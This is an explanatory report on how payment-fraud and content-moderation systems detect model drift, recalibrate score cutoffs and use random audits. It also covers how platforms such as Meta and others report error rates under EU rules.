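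The researchers tested the monitor on harmful content from ten categories left out of the additional models' training. In each attack, they gradually raised the new content's share of traffic from zero to 30%, and they ran ten attacks per category. The monitor detected all 100 attacks, typically after about 420 of the new items had arrived and they made up 11.5% of traffic. It also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 streams with no attack. A much simpler test, which compared the classifier's own scores with its past scores, also detected all 100 attacks and raised no false alarms in the 90 clean streams, but it typically needed about 570 new items to detect an attack.

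Sandoval and Topcu also note that the classifier's block rate is a poor guide to missed harm. Harmful items that the classifier misses are approved and do not change the number of blocks.

Fraud would be harder to detect at these rates. If fraudsters adapt as in the payment example, the extra frauds in the approve band make up only 0.64% of payments, far below 11.5%. Repeated attacks also weakened the monitor. In five trials, the researchers ran one campaign after another and added each earlier attack to the monitor's baseline of normal traffic. In two of the trials, the last campaign caused no alarm. As in Khilar's experiment with coordinated accounts, attack data in the baseline made later attacks look normal.

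### Harm in a small part of the traffic

Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, trained a moderation model on older comments from news sites and tested it on comments from 2017. They ran several monitors side by side, each with its own alarm level:

| Monitor | Change | Alarm level | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall text | 0.078 | 0.30 | No |
| Model's uncertainty | +0.007 | 0.03 | No |
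| Average predicted toxicity | −0.001 | 0.03 | No |
| Share of comments attacking an identity group | +3.3 points | 0.5 points | Yes |
| Missed toxic comments, as a share of all comments | +1.2 points | 0.5 points | Yes |

The monitor of overall text raised no alarm even though attacks on people's identity had become more common. Xin and colleagues conclude that moderators should monitor specific harms as well as the whole stream. But the only monitors that raised an alarm used people's annotations or true labels, not just the text or the model's predictions. The experiment therefore supports labelling specific harms more than it supports label-free monitoring. The measure of missed comments is also ambiguous, since it would rise if the later sample simply contained more toxic comments.

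The second test used a more drastic change, from ordinary toxic comments to hate speech that people had written to fool classifiers. This time the label-free signals worked. The model's uncertainty rose by 0.22, and the share of comments it called toxic rose by 17 percentage points. The overall text monitor reached 0.28, which was below its alarm level, but a level of 0.25 would have caught the change.

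### Failures that unlabelled data can and cannot reveal

Solozobov tested the limit on 1.37 million loans from the lending platform Lending Club, covering 11 years. In one version, he altered the borrowers' features, and PSI for the features rose by up to 1.84. When he instead changed only which borrowers defaulted, no label-free measure changed in any period. This result was certain in advance because none of the measures uses the outcomes. The test therefore confirms the logic but doesn't measure how often such drift occurs. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, by the same author, reports that in a similar test on about 590,000 card payments, the monitors detected every artificial shift in the features and none in the outcomes alone.

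Solozobov compared every period in the loan data with the same starting point, and in later years natural drift alone pushed the combined warning score to its maximum. An additional problem could no longer raise the score, though the separate PSI figures still showed a difference.

For the payment company, the main kinds of failure divide as follows:

| What has happened | What the company can learn without labels |
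|---|---|
| A data feed has broken | The features shift, often sharply, and software logs can confirm the cause |
| New kinds of customers have arrived | The features shift, but the effect on errors is uncertain |
| Only the fraud rate has changed | The share of blocks changes, and the company can estimate the new rate |
| Fraudsters have learned to pass | Blocks may fall, as if fraud had become rarer |
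| Payments with unchanged features have become riskier | Nothing |

A lack of alerts is therefore weak evidence that a cutoff still works, especially against people who try to look normal. Fraud makes up 0.03% of payments in the approve band if fraudsters have left and 0.83% if they have adapted, so the company needs true outcomes from that band to tell which happened. It can wait for chargebacks or have people check a random sample.

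## Recalibration and random audits in fraud operations

When a company suspects its cutoffs have become less accurate, the cheapest repair that works depends on what has changed. Alarms that don't use known outcomes can prompt a search for the cause, but most repairs need recent payments with known outcomes. Fraud teams learn these outcomes from investigators, cardholders who dispute payments and, if they pay for them, random checks of payments that software has approved.

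### Four repairs and their costs

The table lists the repairs from cheapest to most expensive:

| Repair | What changes | What it can fix | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the cutoff | Which scores lead to approval, review or a block | A new base rate or new costs | A poor ranking |
| Refit the score map | The probability attached to each score | A new base rate or overconfident scores | A poor ranking |
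| Retrain the model | The weight of each existing feature | Concept drift that the existing features reveal | Fraud that looks honest in every feature |
| Replace the model | The features or the type of model | Concept drift that only new information reveals | Fraud that no available data reveal |

For a company with one cutoff, refitting the map has the same effect as moving the cutoff. Refitting is more useful when the cutoff varies with the price of the order, as at Amazon, because one new map corrects the cutoff at every price.

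Covariate shift doesn't have its own row because the right repair depends on the score. Awad and Sengar (2026), in *When Does Oversampling Help?*, say that a model needs to adapt only when the link between features and label changes, not when only the mix of cases or the base rate changes. That is right for a model that captures every relevant difference between cases. But in the earlier example of electronics orders and travel bookings with the same score, a change in the mix made the score wrong. The company would have to refit the map for each type of purchase or retrain the model with purchase type as a feature.

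An operator can choose between the first two repairs and the last two by tracking the true and false positive rates as labels arrive. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* reports that a detector based on such rates raised no extra false alarms when only the base rate changed, but detectors based on the overall error rate did.

Retraining can also do harm, for example if undetected frauds enter the training data as honest payments. Sadeghian and colleagues tested a cautious policy that retrains only if an alarm has sounded, enough labels have arrived and the current model has measurably declined. It then tries the new model on part of the traffic and restores the old one if the new one does worse. On 13 data streams, this policy was not consistently better than simpler ones. When retraining was cheap, the best policies were those that retrained often.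 When it was expensive, the cautious policy did better on four streams than retraining after every alarm, retraining on a schedule or never retraining, but only within a limited range of costs. The experiments weighted missed frauds and wrongful blocks equally, which few payment companies would do.

Adding a smaller model on top of the old one can sometimes postpone retraining. FICO's *Closing the Gap on Fraud Model Degradation* describes a simulation in which a model built on data from another period detected 9% fewer fraudulent accounts than one built on data from the test period, at ten false alarms per fraud. With an added layer that adapts to recent fraud, the first model detected 2.3% more than the second. The data are from 2008 and 2009, and FICO sells the fraud-detection software it tested.

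### Investigators' answers and late chargebacks

A bank gets the new labels it needs for retraining in two ways. Investigators call cardholders about the most suspicious payments and get answers within a day. For all other payments, the bank waits for disputes and eventually treats undisputed payments as genuine.

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*, argue that a bank shouldn't pool investigators' recent labels with older ones. Perhaps half of the payments investigators check are fraud, compared with about 0.2% of all payments. The current model also selects which payments they check, so a model trained only on those learns to tell frauds from honest payments that look like fraud, and may be poor at judging ordinary payments.

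They tested this on European card payments, assuming that investigators could check 100 alerts a day and that all other labels arrived after seven days. In the main test, the training data contained 700 investigated payments and 16 days of late labels, or roughly 2.6 million payments. In a pooled set, the recent answers have little influence. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore trained one model on each kind of label and averaged their fraud probabilities:

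$$p=\frac{p_{\text{investigated}}+p_{\text{late}}}{2}.$$

If the first model gives a payment a fraud probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.5, the combined score is 0.7. The table shows the average share of the 100 daily alerts that were fraud:

| Training method | 2013 data | 2014 data |
|---|---|---|
| Late labels only | 54.0% | 54.9% |
| Both kinds, pooled | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Investigated payments only | 60.9% | 59.6% |
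| Two models, averaged | 69.7% | 65.7% |

On the 2013 data, averaging two models caught about 13 more of the roughly 304 daily frauds than pooling did, with the same number of calls. This raised the share that investigators caught from about 19% to 23%. Because of the 100-call limit, cardholders still had to find most frauds themselves.

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, extended the work to more than 75 million online payments. To test how the models responded to sudden change, they joined payments from nonconsecutive months. After the join, the share of checked cards that were compromised fell by 7.7% with the averaged models and by 12.5% with a model trained only on late labels. Separate training therefore reduced the decline caused by drift but didn't prevent it.

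The researchers also tried a standard correction for biased samples, which gives more weight to payments that were unlikely to be selected. It made the alerts less precise because it gave the least weight to the payments most likely to be fraud. The same correction worked when they selected payments at random from those above €500, where selection didn't depend on the fraud label.

These experiments rank each day's payments and alert on the top 100, so the score cutoff changes daily to fit the number of alerts staff can review. A company with fixed cutoffs would also have to recalibrate the averaged score. The model trained on investigated payments was by far the worst at ranking all payments, so it would be a poor basis for the approve band.

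### A cutoff that moves after each error

An operator can adjust the cutoff slightly whenever an outcome arrives, instead of waiting for an alarm. One method builds on conformal prediction, which returns a set of plausible labels instead of a single answer. The operator chooses a level, say 5%, and finds the probability $c$ such that the model gave the true label a probability below $c$ for 5% of past payments. For a new payment, the set includes every label with a probability of at least $c$.

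If $c$ is 0.1, a payment with a fraud score of 0.04 gets only the label "legitimate", and the company approves it. One scored 0.97 gets only "fraud", and the company blocks it. One scored 0.5 gets both labels and goes to a reviewer. An error occurs when a payment's labels don't include the true one, so the company approves a fraud or blocks an honest payment. If new payments come from the same distribution as past ones, this will happen to about 5% of them.

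Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop that condition by letting the level change:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-e_t).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target error rate, $\alpha_t$ is the level in use for payment $t$, and $\gamma$ is the step size. The error $e_t$ is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 otherwise. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.01, three payments might go as follows:

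| Payment | Level before | Outcome | Change, in percentage points | Level after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.00% | Correct | +0.05 | 5.05% |
| Second | 5.05% | Error | −0.95 | 4.10% |
| Third | 4.10% | Correct | +0.05 | 4.15% |

A lower level makes $c$ smaller, so more payments get both labels and the review band widens. One error cancels the effect of 19 correct decisions, so the level stays steady only when one outcome in 20 is an error.

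The guarantee holds however payments change, even if an adversary chooses them. With these settings, the average error over $T$ outcomes differs from 5% by at most $0.96/(0.01\,T)$, which is about one percentage point after 10,000 outcomes. But *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this weaker than the usual guarantee, because it holds only on average over the stream. A month in which reviewers see nearly everything can offset a month with too many errors. The average also counts every reviewed payment as correct, so if half the payments go to review, a 5% error rate overall means 10% among the automatic decisions.

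Rare errors make the step size hard to choose. The company in the payment example makes a wrong automatic decision on about 0.25% of payments. If it used that rate as the target with a step size of 0.01, a single error would push the level below zero, and the company would send about the next 300 payments to review. A smaller step avoids this but makes the level adjust more slowly to a real change.

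Label delay causes a more serious problem, because the method reacts too late and then overcorrects. Suppose the company gets 1,000 outcomes a day, each 30 days late, and uses a step size of 0.0001. Its error rate jumps from 5% to 10%. The cutoff doesn't change for 30 days. Then the level falls by half a percentage point a day and reaches zero after ten days, when every payment goes to a reviewer. If the company processes outcomes in the order of the payments, the errors from the remaining 20 days still arrive and push the level further down, although automatic decisions have already stopped.

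Missing labels bias measured accuracy upward. A company that wrongly blocks a customer may never learn of the mistake. If it counts such cases as correct decisions, measured accuracy rises and the range of scores sent for review narrows.

### How many approved payments to check

Random audits provide labels that don't depend on the model's decisions. They can show whether blocks fell 69% because fraudsters gave up or because they learned to get past the model. A random sample of 1,000 approved payments would contain about 0.3 frauds on average if fraud had fallen to 0.2%, and about 8 if the fraudsters had adapted. If the company concluded that they had adapted whenever it found three or more frauds, it would be wrong about 0.4% of the time in the first case and 1% in the second. At $3 to $20 a check, the sample would cost $3,000 to $20,000.

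A sample of 100 would be too small, since it would contain no fraud 43% of the time even if the fraudsters had adapted. Detecting smaller changes requires much larger samples. If fraud in the approve band doubled from 0.16% to 0.32%, a sample of 1,000 would contain an average of 3.2 frauds instead of 1.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With about 7,500 checks, the company could detect the doubling nearly 90% of the time with a false-alarm rate below 5%, but its review workload would rise by about 15%.

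Blocked payments need fewer checks because errors among them are more common. At the original fraud rate, about 14 of 100 randomly chosen blocked payments would be legitimate.

The company could sample payments at different rates, such as one in 10 just below the review band and one in 100 elsewhere, and then count each fraud it finds as 10 or 100 frauds accordingly. This gives an unbiased estimate as long as every payment has a known chance of selection above zero. The checks also have to use more information than the model has. A reviewer who looks only at the amount, device and address may approve the same disguised fraud that the model approved, whereas a call to the cardholder can expose it.

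Dal Pozzolo and colleagues reject such checks as impractical. In their larger study, they say that investigators would ignore requests to examine probably genuine payments, and that each such request would leave a riskier payment unchecked. But the loss would be limited. If a team with 100 checks a day used 10 of them for random audits, it would catch about seven fewer frauds a day at the precision in the 2013 test, and the loss would probably be smaller if it skipped the lowest-ranked alerts. However, the team would need 100 days to audit 1,000 payments, so random audits can measure slow decay for a team that small but can't give a quick warning.

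### Permission to automate, based on fresh audits

Under Deng's August 2026 framework, a payment goes to a reviewer unless recent random audits support automatic decisions for payments in its score range.

Audits alone aren't enough, because their labels describe payments from days or weeks ago and, by the proof described earlier, past records can't establish the current error rate. The operator therefore has to declare a drift allowance $L$, the most that the error rate could have risen per day, before looking at the errors in the audits. A cutoff passes if

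$$U(k,n)+L\times\text{average age of the audits}\le\alpha.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable error rate, and $U(k,n)$ is an upper confidence bound on the past error rate after $k$ errors in $n$ audits. Relying on old audits therefore uses up part of the error limit as an allowance for drift. With a 2% limit, no drift allowance and 95% confidence in a single test, a cutoff needs at least 149 audits without an error. If the drift allowance takes up half the limit, it needs 299. With a limit of 0.1%, the figures are 2,995 and 5,990. Deng's procedure needs still more, because it divides the allowed chance of a mistake among many cutoffs and periods.

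One of Deng's records shows the calculation for a day of online payments. The company had 6,643 usable audits with 85 frauds, an observed rate of 1.28%. The upper bound was 1.906%, just under the 2% limit, so the system approved all 2,777 payments with scores up to 0.0373. It sent 490 to reviewers, who also audited 308 of the approved ones. True fraud among the approved payments was 1.48%. The audits were 15 days old on average, so this cutoff would have failed if the declared drift had exceeded about 0.006 percentage points a day.

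Deng tested the framework on three public datasets, with simulated audits and label delays. The main results assume no drift:

| | IEEE-CIS | ULB-Worldline | Elliptic++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | Online payments | Card payments | Cryptocurrency transactions |
| Automatic decisions | 84.4% | 67.4% | 81.3% |
| Human reviews, including audits | 24.1% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Fraud among approved cases | 1.38% | 0.013% | 1.93% |
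| Limit on that fraud | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Automatic decisions if drift uses 1% of the limit per period | 53.0% | 40.5% | 73.8% |
| Automatic decisions if drift uses 2.5% of the limit per period | 5.4% | 5.4% | 59.5% |

The shares of automatic decisions and reviews add up to more than 100% because reviewers audit some automatic decisions. A period is a day in the first dataset, an hour in the second and a longer step in the third. Only Elliptic++ had enough evidence for any automatic blocks, so in both payment datasets the system could only approve cases or send them to reviewers.

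The headline figures therefore understate how much the choice of drift allowance matters. In a separate simulation, Deng used drift to make cutoffs unsafe, then tested what happened when the operator declared too little drift. The procedure approved an unsafe cutoff in at most 4.1% of runs when the allowance was correct. That share reached 60.6% with half the correct allowance and almost 100% with none. Deng couldn't estimate a useful allowance from the datasets' own history because there were too few earlier audits. Fraudsters make estimation harder, because those who find a gap can raise the error rate within days after years of slow change.

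Auditing more payments can reduce the total review workload, but only up to a point. On IEEE-CIS, auditing 5% of payments led to a total review rate of 27.0%, because weak evidence left many payments in the review band. Auditing 10% lowered the rate to 23.2%, but auditing 30% raised it to 37.6%. Label delay reduces the share of decisions that can be automated. On Elliptic++, with 20% audited, that share fell from 75.3% without delay to 42.4% with a delay of seven periods.

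The tests don't show that the framework beats a simpler policy. Deng also tested a policy that set cutoffs once from earlier audits and left them fixed. On ULB-Worldline, this fixed policy automated 88.6% of decisions with a review rate of 29.1%, and fraud among approved payments stayed well below the limit. The fixed policy did slightly worse than the framework on IEEE-CIS and slightly better on Elliptic++. A fixed cutoff can look good on data that change little, and ULB-Worldline covers only two days. The framework's benefit would come from refusing automation after a harmful change, which these comparisons hardly tested.

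### When a new model changes the meaning of a score

Retraining or replacing a model can make an old cutoff wrong even if payments haven't changed. Suppose one honest payment in a thousand scores above 0.90 under the old model, but five in a thousand do under the new one. If the company installs the new model and keeps the cutoff at 0.90, it will block five times as many honest payments.

Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, avoids this by tying scores to false positive rates instead of probabilities of fraud. Berlin works at Cisco, where security teams retrain often because attacks change quickly while normal traffic changes slowly. For each new model, the method sorts the raw scores of known honest cases. With 100,000 honest payments, about 100 score at or above the 100th highest, so that raw score corresponds to a false positive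 rate of about 0.1%. The method then converts raw scores to a fixed scale:

| Published score | Honest cases at or above it |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 in 10 |
| 0.30 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.50 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.70 | 1 in 10,000 |

A company that blocks at 0.50 can keep this cutoff through every update, even if the corresponding raw score changes. The score is no longer a probability, so 0.50 doesn't mean an even chance of fraud, and the company can't apply the cost rule directly to the score.

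The number of honest cases needed for a false positive rate $p$, with a relative margin of error $r$, is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{4}{r^2p}.$$

The company needs 64,000 honest payments to estimate a rate of 0.1% to within a quarter of its value, and 640,000 to estimate a rate of 0.01% equally precisely.

Berlin tested the method on a public set of European card payments, fitting the scale on 59,706 legitimate payments and checking it on 139,315 others. At a target of 0.1%, the measured false positive rate was 0.1005%. At a target of 0.01%, it was 0.0093%, but that figure is based on only 13 false positives, and the true rate could be anywhere from 0.005% to 0.016%. The test used one model and one random split, so it shows that the scale works on similar payments but doesn't show whether it remains stable when the model is retrained or in later months.

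Finding known honest payments is harder for a company that blocks automatically, because most of the honest customers with the highest scores are in the block band and get no label. In the payment example, leaving out those 990 customers would remove almost exactly the top 0.1% of honest payments. If the new model ranked them as the old one did, a cutoff meant to block 0.1% of honest payments would block about 0.2%. The company would need to audit blocked payments to avoid this.

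A stable false positive rate doesn't guarantee stable precision, because precision also depends on the base rate. The method depends on honest behaviour staying much the same between updates, but that behaviour changed substantially in March 2020.

### Fraud limits in payment and banking rules

European payment rules tie one kind of automation directly to observed fraud. They normally require strong customer authentication, for example a password together with a code sent to a phone. A technical standard that the European Commission adopted in November 2017 lets a payment provider skip this for remote payments that its risk analysis rates as low-risk, if its fraud rate is low enough:

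| Largest exempt payment | Maximum fraud rate, cards | Maximum fraud rate, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The standard measures fraud by value over 90 days and includes payments that went through strong authentication. If all payments in the running example were card payments of the same size and reviewers stopped every fraud they saw, the company's fraud rate would be about 0.15%, too high for any exemption. If fraud then fell to 0.2% of incoming payments, the rate would be about 0.03%, low enough to exempt payments up to €250.

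Measuring fraud by value can give a very different result from counting cases. In Deng's test on ULB-Worldline, the fraud rate among approved payments was about three times as high by value as by count, because the missed frauds were larger than average.

Under the standard, a provider must report immediately when it exceeds the limit, but it loses the exemption only after exceeding the limit for two quarters in a row. Fraudsters who learn to pass its checks could benefit for months. In 2023 the European Commission proposed replacing the underlying payment law, so providers need to check these limits against the rules now in force.

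In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk. It asked banks to have qualified people independent of a model's developers test its assumptions, to monitor the model in use and to compare its predictions with actual outcomes. The guidance set no maximum fraud rate, and it left banks to decide how large an error justifies moving a cutoff and how to get outcomes for the payments they block. Supervisors can revise or withdraw such guidance, so a bank has to confirm which version applies.

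## Threshold changes and error reporting in content moderation

Social platforms use the same three bands, but they have no equivalent of a chargeback to show when they have approved a bad post. Reviewers apply a written policy to judge whether a post breaks the rules, so the company that makes the decisions also decides which were mistakes.

A platform can also redefine a violation. Meta announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it would remove QAnon and Antifa content when signs of a threat accompany it. A rule change like this causes concept drift the day it takes effect. Topics also change quickly, and footage of an attack can spread within hours, before reviewers have labelled any examples. Users report bad posts and appeal removals, but these cases aren't a random sample, and the platform itself judges them.

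### Measuring errors by sampling

Platforms have people label random samples of content. Meta uses them to estimate prevalence, the share of content views that were of violating content. This differs from the base rate because it counts views instead of posts. A violating post that a million people see counts a million times, and one that software removes before anyone sees it doesn't count. Prevalence doesn't measure what share of violating content the system catches.

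To measure precision, staff label a sample of removed posts and calculate the share that broke the rules. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), two people may label the same post, and a third settles any disagreement.

Measuring prevalence requires a much larger sample than measuring precision because violations are rare. With simple random sampling and 95% confidence, estimating a precision of 90% to within one percentage point takes about 3,500 removed posts. Estimating a prevalence of 0.10% to within 0.01 percentage points takes about 384,000 views. For some violations, Meta reduces the sample it needs by sampling more heavily where they are common. For the rarest, it publishes only an upper limit on prevalence.

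Pinterest measures the prevalence of policy-violating content daily. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model helps choose which views to sample and a language model labels them. The measurements are meant to be frequent enough to reveal new harms, which label-free monitors can miss, as in the DriftGuard test.

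The measurements can also drift. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of adult nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributes the rise to better training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples, so people may not have seen more nudity.

### Meta's higher thresholds

In January 2025, Meta announced changes meant to allow more speech and reduce mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been wrong, not counting action against large spam attacks. The company raised its thresholds for automatic removal, required several layers of review in some cases and turned off systems that made too many mistakes. For less severe violations, it began to rely more on user reports.

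Meta didn't publish the thresholds. By the cost rule given earlier, raising a cutoff from 0.80 to 0.90, for example, would mean treating a wrongful removal as nine times as bad as a missed violation, instead of four times.

Meta says it halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. By August, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), it had cut them by more than 75% on a weekly basis. Its first worldwide precision figures, for the third quarter, were over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram. The latest figures, in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), are about 91% on Facebook and about 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026.

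Meta's reports describe prevalence as largely unchanged in most areas. The main exception is violent and graphic content on Facebook:

| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth, 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First, 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| Third, 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and procedures |
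| Fourth, 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Second, 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Each report compares prevalence with a recent period, so readers can easily miss that the figure tripled in 18 months. Meta attributes a rise in the second quarter of 2025 to its own changes to reduce mistakes. Other categories changed less or improved. On Facebook, the prevalence of bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in early 2025, and the prevalence of adult nudity fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% between late 2025 and mid-2026.

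### What a before-and-after comparison can establish

A company can halve its mistaken removals by removing half as many posts, even if each removal is as likely to be wrong as before. At 90% precision, removing 100 million posts results in 10 million mistakes, and removing 50 million results in 5 million. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) likewise explains that the number of mistakes changes with the number of removals even when precision is stable.

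EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta removed 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier. The company acted on 5.1 million posts for bullying, down from 7.9 million. Meta had also loosened its rules on hateful conduct in January, so some posts it would have removed in 2024 were no longer violations.

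Meta's published figures don't form a single series. If Meta had cut an error rate of 10–20% by 75%, precision would have risen to at least 95%, well above the later worldwide figures. Both sets of figures could be correct if Meta made fewer mistakes mainly because it removed less content, or if precision improved more in the United States than in other countries. Outsiders can't check either explanation because Meta hasn't published the initial number of US mistakes or its US precision.

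Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) also puts mistakes at less than 0.1% of all content. That share is small mainly because most posts are harmless. In the payment example, wrongful blocks are also just under 0.1% of all payments, even though one in seven blocks is wrong.

If Meta's measurements are sound, its comparison shows that mistakes fell after January 2025 and that the prevalence of violating content didn't surge in most categories. The comparison is more convincing where the results go against Meta's interest, such as its report that the changes increased the prevalence of violent content. But it can't isolate the effect of the thresholds, because Meta changed its rules, detection systems and use of user reports at the same time. Meta could have measured that effect by keeping the old thresholds for a random share of posts and having reviewers label samples from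 both groups without knowing which group each post came from.

### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to publish error rates for automated moderation. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first reports to use a common template, which cover July to December 2025. The template asks for accuracy, precision and recall, another name for the true positive rate. Three platforms gave these figures for user content:

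| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

The platforms appear to have measured different things. If accuracy means the share of all decisions that were correct, YouTube's figures fit about 1.1% of items breaking the rules. The software would then catch about one violation in 670, and a system that removed nothing would also be 98.9% accurate. YouTube may count only what software removes without a reviewer, but Trujillo and colleagues don't report an explanation. For advertisements, YouTube reported a recall of 99.96%.

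TikTok's figures are consistent only if about 96% of the items broke the rules, so they can't cover everything people post. Social Media Today reports TikTok's statement that its automated systems acted on 93.8% of all violating content without human review. This matches the company's recall figure, so TikTok may have reported the share of its removals that software made alone as recall. In that case, violations that nobody found would not count as misses.

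Facebook's recall of 52% may therefore reflect a stricter definition rather than a worse system. Its accuracy of 100% is consistent with the low recall if violations are very rare.

Comparing one platform over time is also difficult. TikTok (2025) reported accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025 and, under the new template, 91.8% for the second half. The drop is more likely due to a change in definition than to a tenfold rise in errors within months.

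Platforms must also send a record of each moderation decision to a public database, but Trujillo and colleagues found that the database counts often differ from the platforms' own reports. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative against user content for breaking its terms, but the database holds only 170,000. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked none of their decisions in the database as fully automated.

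Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, point out that the law doesn't define accuracy. A platform could calculate it as the share of decisions not reversed on appeal, and could then raise that figure by granting fewer appeals.

### Scores that change with someone else's model

Some websites get their scores from an outside service, so they set the cutoff but don't control the model. If the service retrains the model, the site's old cutoff can become wrong, as can happen when a fraud model is replaced, but the site may not know the model has changed.

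Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores how toxic a comment seems. In 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues showed that its scores for the same text had changed as Google retrained it. When they used a newer version to rescore text from a public benchmark of language models, the models' toxicity ranking changed. They studied the effect on research results and didn't measure how many comments websites wrongly hid or left up. Jigsaw has announced that it will end the service after 2026. Clients that switch to a replacement will have to choose new cutoffs.

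Platforms that use language models as moderators face a similar risk with each update. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found in 2023 that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% between its March and June versions. That task has little to do with moderation, but the drop shows that a model's answers can change greatly while its name stays the same.

In early 2025, Meta was using language models to remove posts from review queues when it was highly confident the posts broke no rules. Later that year, it said that newer models had outperformed its existing software and human reviewers in a test on celebrity impersonation. It credits language models with the fall in adult nudity on Facebook by mid-2026. These are Meta's own claims, and the reports don't give the models' error rates.

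Meta also said in March 2026 that AI would help measure prevalence in its next reports. If similar models remove posts and label the samples, they may make the same mistakes. A violation that both models miss stays online and doesn't count towards prevalence. The fall in nudity would therefore be more convincing if people had labelled both samples under the same instructions. A platform could use Berlin's method to reset the removal system's cutoff after each update, based on posts that people have labelled as harmless.

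### Bounds from appeals and reports

Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, propose checks that need no random sample. When a platform reverses a removal on appeal, using the original evidence and the same rules, it admits that the removal was a mistake. The number of wrongful removals is therefore at least the number of such reversals, regardless of who appeals. If a platform reverses 47,000 of 1,000,000 removals in this way, at least 4.7% were wrong, and it has missed a target of at most 3%. It has still missed the target unless more than 36% of the reversals were themselves mistaken.

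A platform can't replace the target with the upper limit from its own audit. If moderation gets worse and the audit measures the decline correctly, the limit rises too, so reversals rarely exceed it.

For recall, the check uses posts that the platform left up and then removed after a user reported them. If $T$ is the number of correct removals and $C$ the number of these confirmed misses, then

$$\text{recall}\le\frac{T}{T+C}.$$

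Unreported misses can only lower the true recall, so recall must be below a 95% target once the ratio of confirmed misses to correct removals, $C/T$, exceeds 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. When precision is close to 100%, this limit is also about 5.3% of all removals. At 91% precision, it is about 4.8% of all removals, because fewer of them are correct.

The alarm can go off even when moderation hasn't become worse, because removals also depend on how much bad content people post. Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts a month, including 600,000 pieces of crude spam that it always catches, and confirms 40,000 misses among harder cases, so the ratio of misses to removals is 4%. If the spammers leave, removals fall to 400,000 and the ratio rises to 10% with the same 40,000 misses. Recall has fallen below 95%, but the system catches each kind of content as well as before. If violations of every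 kind had fallen by half, the ratio would have stayed the same.

Late reports can distort the ratio of confirmed reports to removals. If violations suddenly fall by half, removals fall at once, but reports about last month's posts keep arriving. A platform that divides this month's confirmed reports by this month's removals will then overstate how often it misses violations. To correct this, it has to count each report in the period when it left the post up.

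Agarwal and colleagues advise platforms to check first for a change in scope if removals fall as the alarm goes off. But a platform that raises its thresholds also removes less and misses more, so a real decline in recall can look like a change in scope. Sampled prevalence can help distinguish the two, since a rise would suggest that the platform is letting more through.

The recall check also requires a count of every correct removal in the category, whichever system made it. If another team's removals are missing, the calculated limit on recall is too low. A platform can prevent both checks from raising an alarm by granting fewer appeals or confirming fewer reports, so the lack of an alarm doesn't show that moderation is good. Agarwal and colleagues haven't tested the checks on real data.

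Outsiders can't yet apply them to published figures. According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally under the Digital Services Act, or about 50 million. But these totals cover many platforms and kinds of decision, and the law doesn't require a platform to declare a precision or recall target in advance.
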